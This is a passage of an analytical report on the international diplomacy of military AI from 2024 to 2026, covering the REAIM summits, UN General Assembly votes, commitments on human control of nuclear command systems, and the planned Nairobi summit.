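States also voted on individual paragraphs, as Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* records. The paragraph on technical flaws, which mentions hallucinations (false AI outputs presented as fact), passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. Eight states voted against putting the subject on the following year's agenda. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the worry behind the resolution, which was that false or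 corrupted data could "poison" the systems leaders rely on and push those leaders into a hasty launch.

The resolution put France, the United Kingdom and the United States in an awkward position because it quotes their own 2022 formula, though it credits only the first two. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered after the vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, they complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then repeated the formula. The objection is a weak argument against human control, but it shows that these governments want to keep the option of using AI in their nuclear forces.

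According to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained. This complicates the idea that China stayed out of the Blueprint because it wanted to work through the UN, since the resolution was a UN text that quoted the Lima statement approvingly. China may accept human control over the final decision but resist commitments about the systems around it. Only days before the vote, it had called in a white paper on arms control for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, but in general terms.

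### The Shenzhen talks and the latest appeal

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

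Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". This covered AI in general, whereas Bessent's statement was about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

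The main statements since 2022 differ a good deal in what they ask humans to control:

| Statement | Support | What humans should control or take part in |
|---|---|---|
| NPT working paper, August 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 states, four of them nuclear-armed | The same actions |
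| Lima statement, November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 118 states, with six nuclear-armed states against | NC3 systems as a whole |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | China and the United States, by Bessent's account | Military decisions that use AI |

On paper, Shenzhen covers far more than Lima did. But the Lima statement is firmer, because it is specific and China published it as well. REAIM seems to have added little on the subject since Seoul. In its July 2026 survey, the Arms Control Association still cited the Blueprint, and no later REAIM text, for the nuclear commitments of REAIM's endorsers.

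States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control of these weapons. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to maintain such control and warned of the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, the Associated Press reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

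## Who has supported the process, from 2024 to 2026

China, India and Israel were among the governments that attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The organisers again did not invite Russia.

Fewer states endorsed the 2026 REAIM text than the 2024 one, while each related UN resolution passed with a slightly larger majority than the last.

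### The 61 endorsers in Seoul

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the number of endorsers in its summary of the summit, but did not name them. The endorsers that journalists named were mostly the United States and its treaty allies. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) listed France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. *International Guidelines for Military AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentioned Australia and Japan. Canada also endorsed the text. Journalists tend to name well-known countries, so these names probably make the group look more Western than it was. Pakistan, for example, also endorsed it.

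In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, according to RSIS. Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand had not, although Thailand is a US treaty ally.

The Blueprint ends by inviting other states to join. In October 2025 HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, put the number of signatories at 63, while Dutch ministers still gave it as 61 that year. Two states may have joined late, or HCSS may count differently. Its figure for the 2023 Call to Action, 58, was also higher than the Dutch government's, by one.

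Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five more regional consultations in 2025, where they asked governments why they had or had not endorsed the earlier texts. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises the answers. Many obstacles were administrative. Some delegations first saw the Blueprint at the summit itself, too late to get approval from several ministries at home. The hosts sometimes sent separate invitations to two ministries of the same government, which caused friction between the ministries. Governments that had a national policy on AI found it easier to endorse, and those without a policy cited the lack of one as a reason for holding back.

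Other objections were about content. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments disliked the reference to nuclear weapons, and some wanted more emphasis on preventing harm. Others wanted the text to acknowledge the gap between countries that develop AI and those that buy it.

Many states that had not endorsed kept attending the consultations, so a state's absence from the list of endorsers is weak evidence that it opposes the process. South Korea and Spain paid for Afina's study, but that is no reason to doubt the complaints it reports about how the hosts ran the process.

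### Larger majorities at the United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands took the subject to the UN within weeks of the Seoul summit. In November 2024 the First Committee approved their draft resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* names North Korea and Russia as the opponents. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. China, India and Israel, which had declined to endorse the Blueprint, neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

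The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). The resolution encouraged states to share knowledge with developing countries and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

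The UN resolution was much easier to support than the Blueprint. Governments that voted for it agreed to a UN report and some voluntary cooperation, while those that endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul also accepted principles on human responsibility and the use of force. The difference between the 165 votes for the resolution and the 61 endorsements of the Blueprint therefore doesn't mean that another hundred states accepted the Blueprint.

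The secretary-general's report appeared in mid-2025. The Global Commission on REAIM, whose secretariat is HCSS, published its own report, *Responsible by Design*, that September. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, announced it at the UN Security Council on the 24th. *Responsible by Design* took 18 months to produce and makes recommendations to states, armed forces and companies. Its central idea is to build responsibility into a system from the earliest planning stage. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who had defended the Blueprint in Seoul, was one of the commission's experts.

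In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second Dutch and Korean text, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It provided for three days of informal talks among states in Geneva on what to do next. China voted in favour, and Russia again voted against.

The United States also voted no, although it had not opposed the 2024 resolution. It argued that determining the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Outside the UN, the United States also suspended work on its own Political Declaration.

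### The summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. On the second day, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its outcome text, the Pathways to Action, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Neither the United States nor China was among the 35. Ten more states had joined by July, when *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) listed 45.

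The list is strongly European. Of the 45 endorsers, 24 are NATO members and 22 belong to the European Union. Africa has four endorsers (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and Latin America three (Chile, Ecuador and Panama), although the new text no longer mentioned nuclear weapons. Pakistan, Singapore and the Philippines endorsed again, but Brunei did not. Austria, which had not joined the 2023 Call to Action, also endorsed.

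Eight NATO members are missing. Besides the United States, they are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia.

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing joint agreements. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves when their adversaries do not. That fear might be one reason Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia, stayed out. Afina, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies.

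Afina's explanation supports Persi Paoli's earlier warning that a more demanding text would drive countries away. But the US government had also turned against several international efforts on AI since Seoul, and some of its allies may have held back for that reason, regardless of the text.

### What the Pathways to Action add

The new REAIM text has 28 points and is more practical than the Blueprint. Its endorsers invite states, and others where applicable, to:

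- train operators and their commanders before a system enters operational use (13);
- test systems for defined uses, and write testing requirements into procurement (15);
- keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents (18);
- appoint a national contact, such as a chief responsible AI officer (21);
- consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis (23).

Some of the wording is also firmer. Point 16 is an invitation to "conduct" legal reviews of weapons, not just to develop procedures for them, though only in line with existing legal obligations. Point 12 addresses decision-support systems directly: they should support human judgement, not replace it, and the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. This restores some of the 2023 concern about the limits of human overseers that the Blueprint had left out.

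Point 11 includes a warning that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. It mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, neither of which appears in the Blueprint.

If the army that buys software to recommend targets followed these points, it would have to test the software for that use, train the officer beforehand and keep records that investigators could examine after a mistaken strike, but the officer could still approve a target in thirty seconds.

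Like the earlier texts, the Pathways to Action are voluntary, set no deadline and require no progress reports. Many of their points begin with "consider", "encourage" or "promote".

### The Geneva exchanges and the third resolution

The talks provided for in resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering of their kind on military AI. The United States did not attend. The systems experts described included Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April.

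Participants considered a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They agreed on none of these measures, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. However, most thought further talks would be useful.

Much of the discussion was about where to hold the talks. Most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join, as the obvious choice. China supported a new process and accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

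Russia said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations. Just Security said this proposal was perhaps mischievous, because American opposition to an agenda item on emerging technologies had kept the commission from meeting formally that year. The commission works by consensus, so Russia could block any recommendation it disliked.

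The sponsors also had a timing problem. The First Committee would vote in October, but the future of the Geneva group on autonomous weapons would not come up until November. A new body created before then might compete with the Geneva group, but waiting could delay the sponsors by a year.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third Dutch and Korean draft with 171 votes in favour, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. The draft provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. Judging by its name, the dialogue may be more organised than the June talks but less so than a working group with a formal mandate.

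The article describes the vote as adoption by the United Nations, but a committee vote only sends a draft to the full Assembly. Its claim that the resolution is the only one of its kind is too broad, because the Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems also concerns military AI.

Three weeks later, the talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to hold more talks but left open whether future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

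The table lists UN votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The positions on resolution 79/239 are from the First Committee.

| Meeting or vote | Result | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | 61 endorsed | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Not invited |
| Resolution 79/239, November and December 2024 | 165–2–6 in committee, 159–2–5 in the Assembly | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
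| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | In favour | Against |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 endorsed on the day, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| Geneva exchanges, June 2026 | No agreed measures | Absent | Supported a new UN process | Opposed binding rules |
| Third draft resolution, October 2026 | 171 in favour in committee | Unclear from the total | Unclear from the total | Unclear from the total |

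### Is REAIM too exclusive?

In Geneva, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. The organisers have kept Russia, one of the world's largest military powers, out of all three summits. It had a point about this exclusion, since the Blueprint's endorsers promised an "open and inclusive" dialogue.

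But exclusion can't be Russia's only objection, because it also voted against the 2024 and 2025 UN resolutions, which led to talks open to every UN member. Russia insists on consensus, which would let it veto the outcome of any dialogue it joined.

Criticism from HCSS is harder to dismiss because its staff run the Global Commission's secretariat. HCSS acknowledged the complaint that REAIM lacks the UN's inclusiveness and formal legitimacy, and added that the summits had not yet created institutions that could sustain the work.

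Governments raised similar concerns in the 2025 consultations. According to Afina, some participants saw the initiative as Western-led and worried about double standards. Others wanted to know how the hosts decided whom to invite. Visa problems and the reliance on English made it harder for some to take part. Some states also preferred to use their limited money and staff for UN meetings, where the rules of procedure are clear.

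Just Security expects the Dutch and Korean sponsors to reply that the summits bring together people from different sectors and so complement a universal UN process. The Pathways to Action offer much the same defence, describing REAIM as a place where companies, lawyers and engineers can help develop and test practical ideas for other forums to use. Dutch and Korean diplomats told the First Committee in 2024 that they wanted to include as many countries and views as possible.

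There is some evidence for this defence. Participants in every region valued the chance to talk to companies. African officials said that many of the continent's military AI strategies had emerged in 2024 and 2025, and credited the 2024 consultations. The timing fits, but armed forces were adopting AI quickly in those years and some governments would presumably have written strategies anyway. Officials elsewhere said that REAIM's work had informed their legal reviews of new weapons.

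The defence is persuasive when REAIM serves as a workshop for ideas, but less so when the endorsers present their principles as a basis for global norms, because some governments had little chance to influence the text. The UN resolutions partly make up for this by giving those governments another forum in which to state their views.

The UN talks were also incomplete, because the United States stayed away. Just Security argues that a process is universal if every state can join, even if some don't. The Geneva exchanges met that test, but REAIM does not, because Russia cannot attend even if it wants to.

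### The plan for Nairobi

During the week of the Geneva exchanges, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced that his country would host a fourth REAIM summit in April 2027. Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that the Kenyan summit will be the first in Africa and the first in the Global South. Thigo said that it would focus on practical implementation, including training and the readiness of institutions.

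Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and both African consultations. In *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, Kenya's Ministry of Defence says it wants AI to strengthen "military effectiveness" without compromising human responsibility or accountability.

Just Security suggests that the organisers use the Nairobi summit to give countries of the Global South better access to the companies that develop military AI. This would help governments that mostly buy these systems from abroad. In the 2025 consultations, such governments asked for guidance on procurement and clarity about who is liable when a system fails after the sale. A summit could help them compare contracts and question suppliers directly, even if the United States, China and Russia endorsed nothing.
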